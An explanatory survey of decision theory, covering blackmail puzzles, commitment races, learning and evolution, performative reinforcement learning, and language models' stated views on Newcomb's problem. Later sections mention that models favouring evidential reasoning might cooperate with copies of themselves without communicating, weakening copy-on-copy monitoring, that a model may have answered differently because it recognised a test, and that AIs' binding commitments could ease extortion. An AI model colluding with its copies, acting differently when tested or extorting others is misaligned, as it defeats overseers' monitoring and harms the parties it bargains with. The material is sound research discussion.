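In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, the sender finds evidential agents whose buildings have no termites, writes to them and collects their money. Causal and functional agents never pay, so he can honestly write to them only if they do have termites, and then they get a valuable warning free. The entry also records Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail".

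An evidentialist can reply, as with the baseball bets, that among people who receive the letter, those who pay do better. But this doesn't help an evidential agent keep her money, because she is the kind of person the predictor writes to.

The tickle defence fails here, because the homeowner pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly. She also pays if she is certain that she will, since refusing would still be a sign of termites. She would avoid paying only if she gave it a probability of exactly zero, in which case EDT couldn't evaluate paying. Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to show that near-certainty can itself be harmful. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it intended, and it then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If an evidential agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a cosmic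 ray has hit it, so it takes the $1.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents counterexamples to both older theories and argues that FDT solves them all. An FDT agent refuses to pay for the letter, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think such an agent also declines the boxes. But adopting updateless EDT is a smaller change that also protects an evidential agent against the letter, because refusing is the better policy when judged before any letter arrives.

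Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) gives a newer case in which nobody has to predict anyone else. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. Red is 90% likely if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. If John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and his captors then erase his memory. He is certain he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

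If John doesn't pay, seeing red makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, the red light in front of him may be one he has already rigged, so it is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein show that his confidence is then between 50% and 90%. If he weights every red flash he might be seeing by its probability, his confidence is about 87%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay the dollar if he cares enough about avoiding torture, even though doing so doesn't affect the coin.

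The calculation depends on how someone who may have lost his memory should reason. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once, and on that view paying does not improve his outlook. Isaacs and Levinstein also accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, though they reject such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option. The case is more realistic than XOR blackmail but a less secure objection to EDT.

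### Committing too early

Updateless and functional agents can lose in a different way. They resist threats by following a policy that looked best from an earlier point of view. When several agents do this, each may gain by committing to a policy before the others do.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares the situation to a game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. Suppose that driving straight while the other swerves is worth 3, swerving alone is worth 1, both swerving is worth 2 to each, and a crash is worth −10. Let *q* be the probability that the other driver has already thrown out his wheel without looking. Throwing out one's own is better than swerving when

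$$3(1-q)-10q>2(1-q)+q$$

which means when *q* is below 1/12. If both drivers think a blind commitment by the other is unlikely, both make one, and they crash.

In such a race, who moves first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on who commits earlier in time. An agent that commits before thinking about its rival can't be swayed, so a rival that works out what it has committed to will adapt. Learning more can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. *The Commitment Races problem* describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, which gives an agent a reason to do it as soon as possible, perhaps before it knows enough.

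Well-meant commitments can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but have different ideas of a fair demand. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives $50 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is $100 for A and $50 for B, so A gets about $67 and B about $33. If A has committed to fighting for the second division and B for the first, their demands add up to $117, and each believes it is only standing up to a bully.

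Kokotajlo argues that clever agents may not avoid this problem even if they foresee it. They would all be better off thinking longer, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He also expects AIs to make binding commitments more easily than people do, since they could alter their own code. He didn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious, though in 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

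Another reply is that a well-designed agent should never be worse off for knowing something. It could reward others for openly choosing their part of a good joint plan, so that they gain nothing by committing to extreme demands. This works if the others expect to be treated this way and have similar ideas about which plans are good. An agent that doubts either of these conditions may still think it dangerous to learn more.

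According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), developers are likely to have good reasons to build AIs that can make credible commitments, such as a promise to erase private information. The same ability could make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

Researchers have looked for commitments that make a clash less harmful. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to a game that are certain to leave every player better off. One method is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain options and others can check afterwards whether they kept the promise. For example, if two rivals give up their most destructive weapons and still fight in exactly the cases where they would have fought anyway, the fighting harms both of them less, though it doesn't settle who was entitled to what. This assumes that the rivals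 will play the new game in the same way as the old one, and the paper's results depend on assumptions of this kind.

An agent that waited to commit until it knew everything would miss some good deals, just like someone who hears about Omega's coin only after it lands. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, two groups that each have an even chance of controlling some resource might agree to share it, but once one group has it, that group no longer gains by agreeing.

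### Taking nearly everything from a causal agent

Some supporters of updateless and functional theories claim that agents following these theories could take almost all the gains from dealing with a causal agent or any successor it builds. The usual example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the second player is updateless and refuses anything below $9.99. A causal agent that knows this offers $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than nothing.

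The causal agent could try to protect itself by building a successor that never offers more than $5. This would work if the other player responded to the successor's actual behaviour. But the claim assumes that the other player has already predicted what the original agent would do, including what it would build, and will keep refusing low offers regardless. The causal agent treats this policy as fixed, as it does the researcher's prediction in retro blackmail, so it sees no benefit in a stubborn successor and builds one that offers $9.99.

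This works only if the causal agent is convinced that the refusals are real, and if the updateless agent can predict the original agent well and tell which agents are successors of causal ones. Critics point out that a successor could conceal its history or pretend to have been updateless from the start. It is also unclear which agents count as successors. If having any causal ancestor were enough, an updateless AI could be an easy target just because of who built it. And a causal agent that became powerful before any rival existed might prevent one from arising.

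An agent that can't tell whom it is dealing with may lose by being greedy. Suppose a fraction *r* of proposers will offer whatever is needed, and the rest will offer up to $5. Insisting on $9.99 earns $9.99*r* on average, while insisting on $5 earns $5 from everyone. Insisting on $9.99 is better only if *r* is above 50.05%. Two agents that each insist on $9.99 get nothing from each other, so they also face a commitment race.

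Evidential agents can share CDT's weakness. An evidential agent that already knows for certain which offers the other player will refuse also offers $9.99, because its offer is no longer evidence about the other player's policy. Both agents are exposed because they treat the other player's policy as settled and choose the best response to it.

### Avoiding the exploiter

An agent can also protect itself without changing its theory, by avoiding those who would exploit it. Bales, writing about the axioms of expected utility, notes that even there, exploitation arguments don't support every axiom. An agent that violates the continuity axiom might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it isn't certain to lose by doing so.

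Bales argues that an agent loses nothing through a weakness that nobody exploits. To exploit it, others have to know about it, want to take advantage of it and have the means. If an AI has odd preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Removing the weakness also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning about finance, and it gives no protection against fraud or force. Company boards that decide by majority vote can end up with circular preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent, yet firms in ruthless markets still use such boards. Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably push AIs towards immunity to such exploitation mainly in situations they are likely to meet, especially where it is a serious risk.

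If that is right, a causal agent could deal with the seller by keeping its code secret, buying an unpredictable source of randomness, or refusing to trade with anyone who has studied it. An evidential homeowner could ask a friend to throw away suspicious letters before she reads them. These precautions would leave both theories unchanged, but they aren't always free. The $0.20 that the causal buyer pays the seller on Monday is itself a price for avoiding her.

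An agent also cannot assume that exploiters will stay rare. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the box seller has an incentive to seek out causal agents because she profits from them, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem gives away up to a million dollars. Bales acknowledges that adversaries who obtain an AI's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

An agent's response should therefore depend on what each precaution costs. If keeping its code secret costs $100 a year, secrecy is worthwhile against the box seller only if she would otherwise sell the agent more than 400 boxes a year, at an average loss of $0.25 each. An agent whose code is already public can't protect itself this way, and may find it cheaper to change how it makes decisions.

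## What learning and evolution select for (from 2018)

An agent that keeps losing money to someone like the box seller may change without reconsidering its decision theory. If it learns from experience, it will make costly choices less often, and if it competes with other agents, those that choose better will leave more successors. Neither process needs anyone to specify a decision theory, which raises the question of which one, if any, agents come to follow when only success shapes what they do.

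### When like meets like

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy's fitness is the average payoff of the animals that play it, and fitter strategies spread. The simplest calculation assumes that animals meet at random, so a cooperator and a defector are equally likely to meet a cooperator, just as each state in Savage's formula has the same probability whichever act the agent considers. But encounters are often not random. For example, relatives tend to live near each other and behave alike.

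Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), argued that Jeffrey's theory provides the right framework for such cases. Let P(Aᵢ | B) be the share of B-players' encounters that are with Aᵢ-players, and let *u*(B, Aᵢ) be the payoff to B in those encounters. The fitness of B is then

$$F(B)=\sum_i P(A_i\mid B)\,u(B,A_i)$$

This is EDT's formula, with the animal's strategy in place of the act and its partner's strategy in place of the state.

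Take the twin prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Suppose a fraction *x* of the population cooperates. Each animal meets its own type with probability *r*, the degree of assortment, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The two fitnesses are

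$$F(C)=2\big[r+(1-r)x\big]-1\qquad F(D)=2(1-r)x$$

and the difference, F(C) − F(D), is 2*r* − 1. Cooperation therefore spreads only if *r* is above one half, however common or rare cooperators are. This agrees with the earlier result that an evidential agent cooperates with an imperfect copy only if the copy matches her more than 75% of the time. When half the population cooperates and *r* is one half, an animal's partner matches it exactly 75% of the time.

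The animals don't calculate any of this, since each plays the strategy it inherited. A causal decision theorist can also accept the whole calculation. Any single cooperator would have earned 1 more by defecting against the same partner, but selection depends on how well cooperators do on average compared with defectors, and the two groups have different partners. If animals inherited decision theories instead of strategies, a lineage of causal reasoners would defect, meet mostly its own members when *r* is high, and die out, even though none of them would have made a mistake by CDT's standard.

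### Repeating what has worked

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a single agent that follows the "law of effect", which means that in each Newcomb-like problem it does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. He shows that this leads to EDT and calls the proof trivial. Over many rounds, the average reward after an act approaches the expected reward conditional on that act, which is the quantity that EDT maximizes.

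A learner that tries each choice many times against Newcomb's 99% accurate predictor will average about $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, as EDT calculates, so it will keep taking one box.

This rule is appealing partly because nobody can test a counterfactual. Once the agent has taken one box, no observation will show what it would have earned by taking both. But a learner that looks into the opaque box after each round, and assumes that its choice made no difference to the contents, can work out what each act would have earned. By that calculation, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in every round, so this learner comes to two-box from the same experience. Learning from experience therefore favours EDT only if the learner counts just the rewards it actually received.

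What a learner comes to choose also depends on whose experience it learns from. Suppose the gene in the smoking example causes frequent bouts of illness instead of cancer, so that one person can learn about them from her own life. Smoking doesn't change whether she has the gene, so she falls ill just as often when she smokes as when she abstains, and her own record favours smoking. If she learns from other people's records, she will see that smokers are ill more often, and she may give up a harmless pleasure. Oesterheld's rule is to repeat what worked in problems of a similar structure, but someone still has to decide which past cases count as similar.

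### Who calculates the reward

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes an agent whose reward comes from an overseer rather than directly from the world. The agent tries to maximize a score the overseer gives it after it acts. The overseer wants the score to reflect how well things turned out and may have to estimate this. The setup therefore involves two decision theories, the one the agent uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it.

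Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores the agent accordingly. The overseer doesn't need to estimate the payoff, so the choice depends only on the agent's decision theory. A causal agent takes both boxes, and an evidential agent takes one.

In the other version, the overseer's theory determines what the agent does. The money goes into a hidden investment, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who uses ordinary conditional expectations gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 for taking both. A causal agent then takes one box too, because its act causes the higher score. If the overseer instead uses causal expectations, she gives the same probability to the million whatever the agent did. Taking both boxes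 then always scores 1,000 more, so both kinds of agent take both.

An overseer who believes in CDT can therefore get the behaviour she wants only by giving scores that she knows are inaccurate. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that the opaque box is probably empty, so the conditional expectation is her most accurate estimate of what the agent earned. But if she gives accurate scores, she trains the agent to take one box, which she thinks is the wrong choice.

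Oesterheld suggests that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have her score each act before she sees its results, though such scores are less accurate, which may slow learning. His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it leaves open which theory a real learning algorithm follows while still forming its estimates.

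### Where a learner can settle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Its standard theory assumes the environment responds only to what the program does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that also respond to the program's policy, including how likely it is to take each act.

They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. If other drivers don't know which style it is using, careful driving may well look better, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the extra travel time. But once self-driving cars are common and known to be always careful, other drivers cut them off. Journeys then take much longer than the random trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

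Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate the future reward from each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that while it is in force, no other act would earn more than the ones it uses.

The proof requires that the learner eventually take the highest-rated act almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Suppose it settled on a policy that uses one act when another would earn more under that policy. Its estimates would come to reflect the difference and it would switch to the better act, so it wouldn't have settled.

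In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that draws its act from the same policy, always defecting is the only ratifiable policy. If the policy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 on average and defecting earns 2*p*, so defecting is always better by 1. Yet the policy earns *p* on average, so the best policy is to always cooperate.

When Death can predict the traveller's policy but not his coin toss, choosing each city with equal probability is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one. But a learner that always strongly favours the city with the higher estimated value can't settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues found that a learner that shifts its probabilities more smoothly usually settles on the best policy in a slightly altered version of the problem, provided it reduces its random exploration slowly enough. In some other problems, even smooth learners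 never settle on any policy.

### Two ways of filling the box

How the predictor works determines what a value-based learner does in Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that the learner's policy takes one box, and suppose that the predictor reads the policy and puts in the million with probability *p*. One-boxing is then worth V₁ and two-boxing V₂, where

$$V_1(p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p\qquad V_2(p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

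and the policy as a whole earns

$$J(p)=p\,V_1(p)+(1-p)\,V_2(p)=1{,}000+999{,}000\,p$$

Taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, although always taking one earns the most. A learner that changes its policy gradually and keeps its estimates up to date will drift towards two-boxing. If it starts at *p* = 0.5, its average reward falls from $500,500 to $1,000, even though at every stage it moves towards the act that pays more.

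Now suppose the predictor forecasts the act itself with 99% accuracy, even when the learner chooses at random. One-boxing then earns more whatever *p* is, so the learner comes to take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem, because the rewards depend only on the act. They think the other version is more realistic for AI, since a program can choose effectively at random while anyone with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

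Their theorem restricts where a learner can settle, but a learner whose policy keeps changing may see something different. Suppose the predictor reads the policy, and the learner spends 1,000 rounds at *p* = 0.6 and another 1,000 at *p* = 0.4. On average, its results will be:

| Rounds | One-boxing: times tried | Million present | Two-boxing: times tried | Million present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 (*p* = 0.6) | 600 | 360 | 400 | 240 |
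| Next 1,000 (*p* = 0.4) | 400 | 160 | 600 | 240 |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 480 |

Within each thousand rounds, two-boxing earned $1,000 more on average. Over all 2,000 rounds, one-boxing averaged $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000, because the learner one-boxed more often in the thousand rounds when the million was more often there. A learner that uses only its latest rounds will therefore favour two-boxing, while one that averages over its whole history will favour one-boxing.

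This can make a lasting difference. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. Consider a learner that keeps a running average for each act, nearly always takes the act with the higher average, and tries the other act less and less often. If it starts by taking one box, it earns about 10 a round, and its rare trials of two-boxing earn 15. Once the average for two-boxing passes 10, it switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing earns only 5. Its average soon falls below 10, and the learner switches back. The learner never settles, so it doesn't violate the theorem, but it takes one box in nearly every round. If it had started by taking both boxes, it would have kept doing so, because its trials of one-boxing would have earned nothing.

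A learner that stops exploring altogether can also keep one-boxing, because it never finds out what taking both boxes would pay. Bell and colleagues show that only a weaker form of ratifiability applies to such learners, and one-boxing satisfies it.

### Comparing whole policies

Selection can compare whole programs instead of individual acts. Someone could run a hundred programs, each with its own fixed probability of taking one box, for many rounds and copy those with the highest total reward. If the predictor reads each program's policy, every extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990 a round on average. If it forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, every extra point adds $9,790. In both cases, the programs most likely to one-box become the most common.

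| What the process compares | Predictor forecasts the act | Predictor reads the policy |
|---|---|---|
| What each act would earn with the boxes held fixed | both boxes | both boxes |
| Average reward after each act under the current policy | one box | both boxes |
| Total reward of whole policies | one box | one box |

Comparing whole policies can also produce behaviour that neither CDT nor EDT recommends. In the counterfactual mugging, programs that pay Omega earn more on average than programs that refuse, so selection by total reward favours paying. A value-based learner instead treats Omega's request as a separate situation. Paying in that situation always costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse. The programs that survive selection by total reward act like updateless agents whose prior matches their training conditions. If the coin had landed heads in fewer than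 about 1% of training rounds, selection would have favoured refusing.

Even selection among whole policies favours one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the policy under selection. Suppose the predictor knows only the proportion *x* of one-boxing programs in the population, and fills every program's box with probability *x*. Two-boxers then earn $1,000 more than one-boxers on average, so they spread, *x* falls, and eventually everyone gets only $1,000. If whole populations competed, those with more one-boxers would earn more, and selection would favour one-boxing again. Which choice selection favours therefore depends on what the prediction is correlated with and on whether the process compares programs or populations.

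### Learning how the environment responds

Research on environments that respond to policies has since become a field called performative reinforcement learning. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, credit Bell and colleagues with first proposing the setting. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines two goals for a learner. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, with that environment held fixed. It is *performatively optimal* if it earns the most after the environment responds to it. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor reads the policy, always taking both boxes is stable and always taking one is optimal.

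Chen and Huang (2025) say in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods in the field aimed only for stable policies. These methods retrain repeatedly by observing the environment that the current policy produces, finding the best policy for it, and deploying that policy. If retraining starts with a one-boxer, the box is full, so the process deploys a two-boxer. The box is then empty, but two-boxing is still best, so the process stops.

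Chen and Huang's method compares the total returns of slightly different policies instead. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with *p* = 0.49 earns $490,510 and one with *p* = 0.51 earns $510,490, so the method moves towards one-boxing. To guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy in general, they add a bonus for acting randomly, which has to be large if the environment responds strongly to the policy. With Newcomb's rewards scaled between 0 and 1, their condition for this guarantee requires such a large bonus that the best policy, counting the bonus, takes one box only about 54% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in a problem this simple, comparing returns works without the bonus.

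Basu and colleagues correct a widely used family of methods called policy gradients, which Bell and colleagues had left for future work. These methods estimate how the reward would change if the policy changed slightly, and adjust the policy in the direction that seems to improve it. In Newcomb's problem, the full effect of a small increase in *p* has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=\underbrace{V_1-V_2}_{-1{,}000}+\underbrace{p\,\frac{dV_1}{dp}+(1-p)\,\frac{dV_2}{dp}}_{+1{,}000{,}000}$$

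The first part is the effect of taking one box more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same. An ordinary policy gradient includes only this part, so it moves towards two-boxing. The second part is the policy's effect on what is in the box. Basu and colleagues add this part and a similar term for problems in which the policy also affects which situation comes next.

For one class of problems, the method provably comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the best possible return, where γ is the discount factor. This is a wide margin, since with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. The experiments are more encouraging, as the method earned significantly more than two methods that aim for stability. But the learner must estimate how its environment responds to its policy. If its model leaves out the link between its policy and the prediction, the second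 term is zero and the learner takes both boxes again.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, does not assume that the environment responds smoothly to the learner. The learner may use a mixture, drawing a policy at random at the start of each episode. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm can always reach *local* stability, which gives weight only to situations the learner's own policies reach. *Global* stability also counts situations that a rival policy would reach, and in some environments no mixture comes close to it. The local test can miss large improvements for the same reason that Wyeth's swimmer stays on her island. Because she never enters the water, the test gives no weight to the bad choices she would make there, and staying looks best as long as she would make them.

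Neither test rewards one-boxing. Both evaluate the rival policy in the environment that the learner's own policy produced, ignoring how the rival would have changed it. In Newcomb's problem, a rival that always takes both boxes therefore earns $1,000 × *p* more on average than a learner that one-boxes with probability *p*, and the only stable mixture is to take both every time.

Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent avoids this result because it scores whole policies and already knows how they affect the outcome. They report that the same approach finds the best policies in a version of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game. Bell and colleagues mention a possible middle course, training a learner to predict any policy's return from a description of it, but say it remains to be seen whether this is practical.

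Learners with different decision theories can all take one box. A learner might treat its act as evidence of what the box contains, follow the policy that looked best in advance, or wrongly believe that its choice puts the money there. All three earn the same rewards while the box is opaque, so training on that problem cannot favour one over another. If the box then became transparent and each learner saw the million for the first time, the updateless learner, following its original policy, would still leave the thousand, while the other two would have reason to take both boxes.

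## What language models endorse as they become more capable (from 2024)

Those three learners all take one box, but nobody could tell why by watching them. An observer can at least question a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it by people, and then goes through further training that rewards good answers. No current model is close to an ideal agent, but the models have become much more capable within a few years, so researchers can check whether their views on Newcomb's problem have changed too. Whether the models act on those views is a separate question, because a quiz answer doesn't commit a model to acting on it.

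### Testing understanding and opinion

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the main test, DTBench. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions.

Of these questions, 407 test understanding and have correct answers. For example, the model might have to say what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. Random guessing scores 40%. A second expert checked every answer, and the team believes that a perfect reasoner would score at or close to 100%. The other 130 questions are about the model's own attitude, such as whether it would take one box. Because these have no correct answers, Epoch leaves them out of the score but records how often a model's answers match EDT's.

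A committed two-boxer could score 100% on the first part, since she can work out what EDT recommends without agreeing with it. The test's design therefore does not guarantee that better understanding will go with any particular opinion.

### More capable models like CDT less

In practice, greater capability does go with one view. In 2026, researchers compared models' rejection of CDT's answers with several measures of progress. The table gives correlation coefficients, where 1 means the models lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no such trend.

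| Measure of progress | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench's understanding questions | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena, a more general measure | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date (for Anthropic, flagship models only) | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Across all developers, the correlation with scores on DTBench's understanding questions is about 0.8, and it is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. This share is 94% for Anthropic's models, 64% for all models and only 30% for OpenAI's, so most of the differences in opinion among OpenAI's models have some other source.

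The nearly straight line for Anthropic's models is also less informative than it looks, because release date fits as well as understanding does. Anything Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next, such as their training text, would fit too.

A mundane explanation is that all models lean towards EDT equally, and the more capable ones make fewer mistakes in working out which answer EDT favours. Suppose a model picks EDT's answer whenever it understands a two-option question, and otherwise guesses. If it understands 40% of the questions, about 70% of its answers will match EDT, and if it understands 90%, about 95% will.

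Researchers tested this by grouping the questions about each scenario. A model's general ability still helped to predict its opinion about a scenario after they controlled for how well it answered the factual questions on that scenario. This counts against the explanation that more capable models hold different opinions only because they understand the scenarios better, but doesn't rule it out. A few questions measure a model's understanding of a scenario only roughly, and general ability may capture some of the understanding they miss.

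### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic ran the same questions on its models and reported the same correlation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety.) For the June card, Anthropic also varied how much each model reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, the models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

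Varying how long the same model reasons gives better evidence that reasoning matters than comparing different models, because the model's training stays the same. The researchers who calculated the correlations found their results too noisy to support strong conclusions, partly because the newest models hardly improved on the understanding questions when they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chance to recall what people have written about a problem, so even a clear effect wouldn't show that the model had worked out the answer for itself.

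Anthropic then read what Mythos 5 wrote while it was deciding. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. Overall, it followed FDT, as it understood the theory, in 100 of the 102 cases. EDT fits at most 92 of its choices, and CDT fits only ten.

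Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT, although it had no expert labels for what FDT recommends and relied on the model's own interpretation. In one of the 12 cases, the model faced a version of XOR blackmail with a $150 million scandal. It refused to pay and gave the argument about policies. But it also recognised the problem, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it came from, and noted which answer the question's author would expect. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

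Anthropic has a practical reason to ask which decision theory its models favour. Models that favour EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with them. Neither of Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 (May) and Claude Opus 5 (July) lists a section on decision theory.

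### Evidential or functional?

DTBench, built to compare EDT with CDT, can hardly distinguish EDT from FDT or UDT, because all three one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with an exact twin. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 commentary on the system card, argues that the graph shows a trend towards some other pattern of choices, which a test of EDT against CDT captures poorly. It points out that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT, and that Mythos answered nearly all the understanding questions correctly but fell far short of always giving EDT's answer to the attitude questions.

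Members of the DTBench team explain in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that they included very few problems like the smoking lesion because EDT's answer to them is disputed. FDT recommends smoking. Critics of EDT say that it recommends abstaining, but its defenders reply with the tickle defence, so the team did not assume that the critics are right. A few other questions resemble Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail or the counterfactual mugging, where an agent that updates on what it sees chooses differently from an updateless one. One team member knows of no case where FDT clearly differs from updateless EDT. The team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately, mostly by adding questions on which the theories disagree.

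The team also examined the 17 cases, excluding questions with an obvious confounding factor, in which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. In 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer, so the model was departing from FDT as well. In one of these, a version of the smoking lesion, it made the choice equivalent to giving up smoking, although EDT and FDT both recommend smoking. Of the other four cases, two were ones where updating makes a difference, one was unclear, and one separated the theories only because the question mentioned EDT by name. A preference for FDT could therefore explain at most four of the 17. Opus 4.7 looks more like a model that usually rejects CDT than one that consistently follows FDT.

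Models are much more definite when asked for their favourite theory, and they typically name FDT or UDT rather than EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, though Fable often added that it favoured the broader family of theories.

### Where the agreement might come from

The trend away from CDT appears across developers, and in Anthropic's tests it also appears within a single model as it thinks for longer. The most interesting possible explanation is that better reasoners see what is wrong with CDT. Some commentators accept this explanation and say the models are becoming less confused, but it assumes that CDT is wrong, which is the point in dispute. Philosophers who understand both theories well still disagree, so understanding alone can't be enough to make someone reject CDT.

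The models' training data also includes a great deal about decision theory, much of it from LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 of the forum's users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, whereas philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. The models all chose FDT, which suggests that the forum influenced them. Many arguments against CDT support EDT or a policy-based version of CDT equally well, and it would be surprising if two models from different companies had independently reasoned their way to a theory that its supporters developed largely in one community. It is less clear why training on LessWrong would produce a trend. Perhaps newer models are trained on more of this text, or more capable ones retain it better.

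Models also learn from each other. If other companies train on text that Claude wrote, their models may pick up Claude's opinions along with its skills. The correlation holds without Anthropic's models, but the remaining models could still have learned from Claude, so we shouldn't count each developer's models as independent evidence.

A model may also say what it thinks someone wants to hear. One suggestion is that Claude predicts which answer Anthropic would like. In an informal test, Fable 5 took both of Newcomb's boxes under an ordinary prompt, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Deference to philosophers seems to have pushed the model towards CDT's answer, so deference can't straightforwardly explain the trend away from CDT, although deferring to Anthropic might have a different effect. The result also shows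 that a model's opinions can be inconsistent, since Fable names FDT as its favourite theory every time, and FDT recommends taking one box.

Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an assistant notices that a program will train an AI to act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the "CDT" answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also say no. Questions like this account for another 16 of the model's answers that didn't fully match EDT. They lower its score, but they wouldn't create an upward trend unless more capable models answered them differently for some unrelated reason.

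Finally, the cause may be reinforcement learning in which several models interact. One commentator thinks this is the most likely cause, but says that most such training they know of is not adversarial. If several copies of a model share a reward for a joint result, training could favour cooperation without teaching the models any decision theory.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. It seems unlikely that every developer deliberately trained its models away from CDT. If they didn't, the shift is a side effect of training for something else, and some people worry that models' values could drift in the same way. The trend is therefore weak evidence about how an ideal agent would choose. It would be much stronger evidence if models trained without any text about Newcomb's problem also moved away from CDT as they improved.

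### How models treat a similar partner

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma rather than answer questions about playing against a twin. They first told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level.

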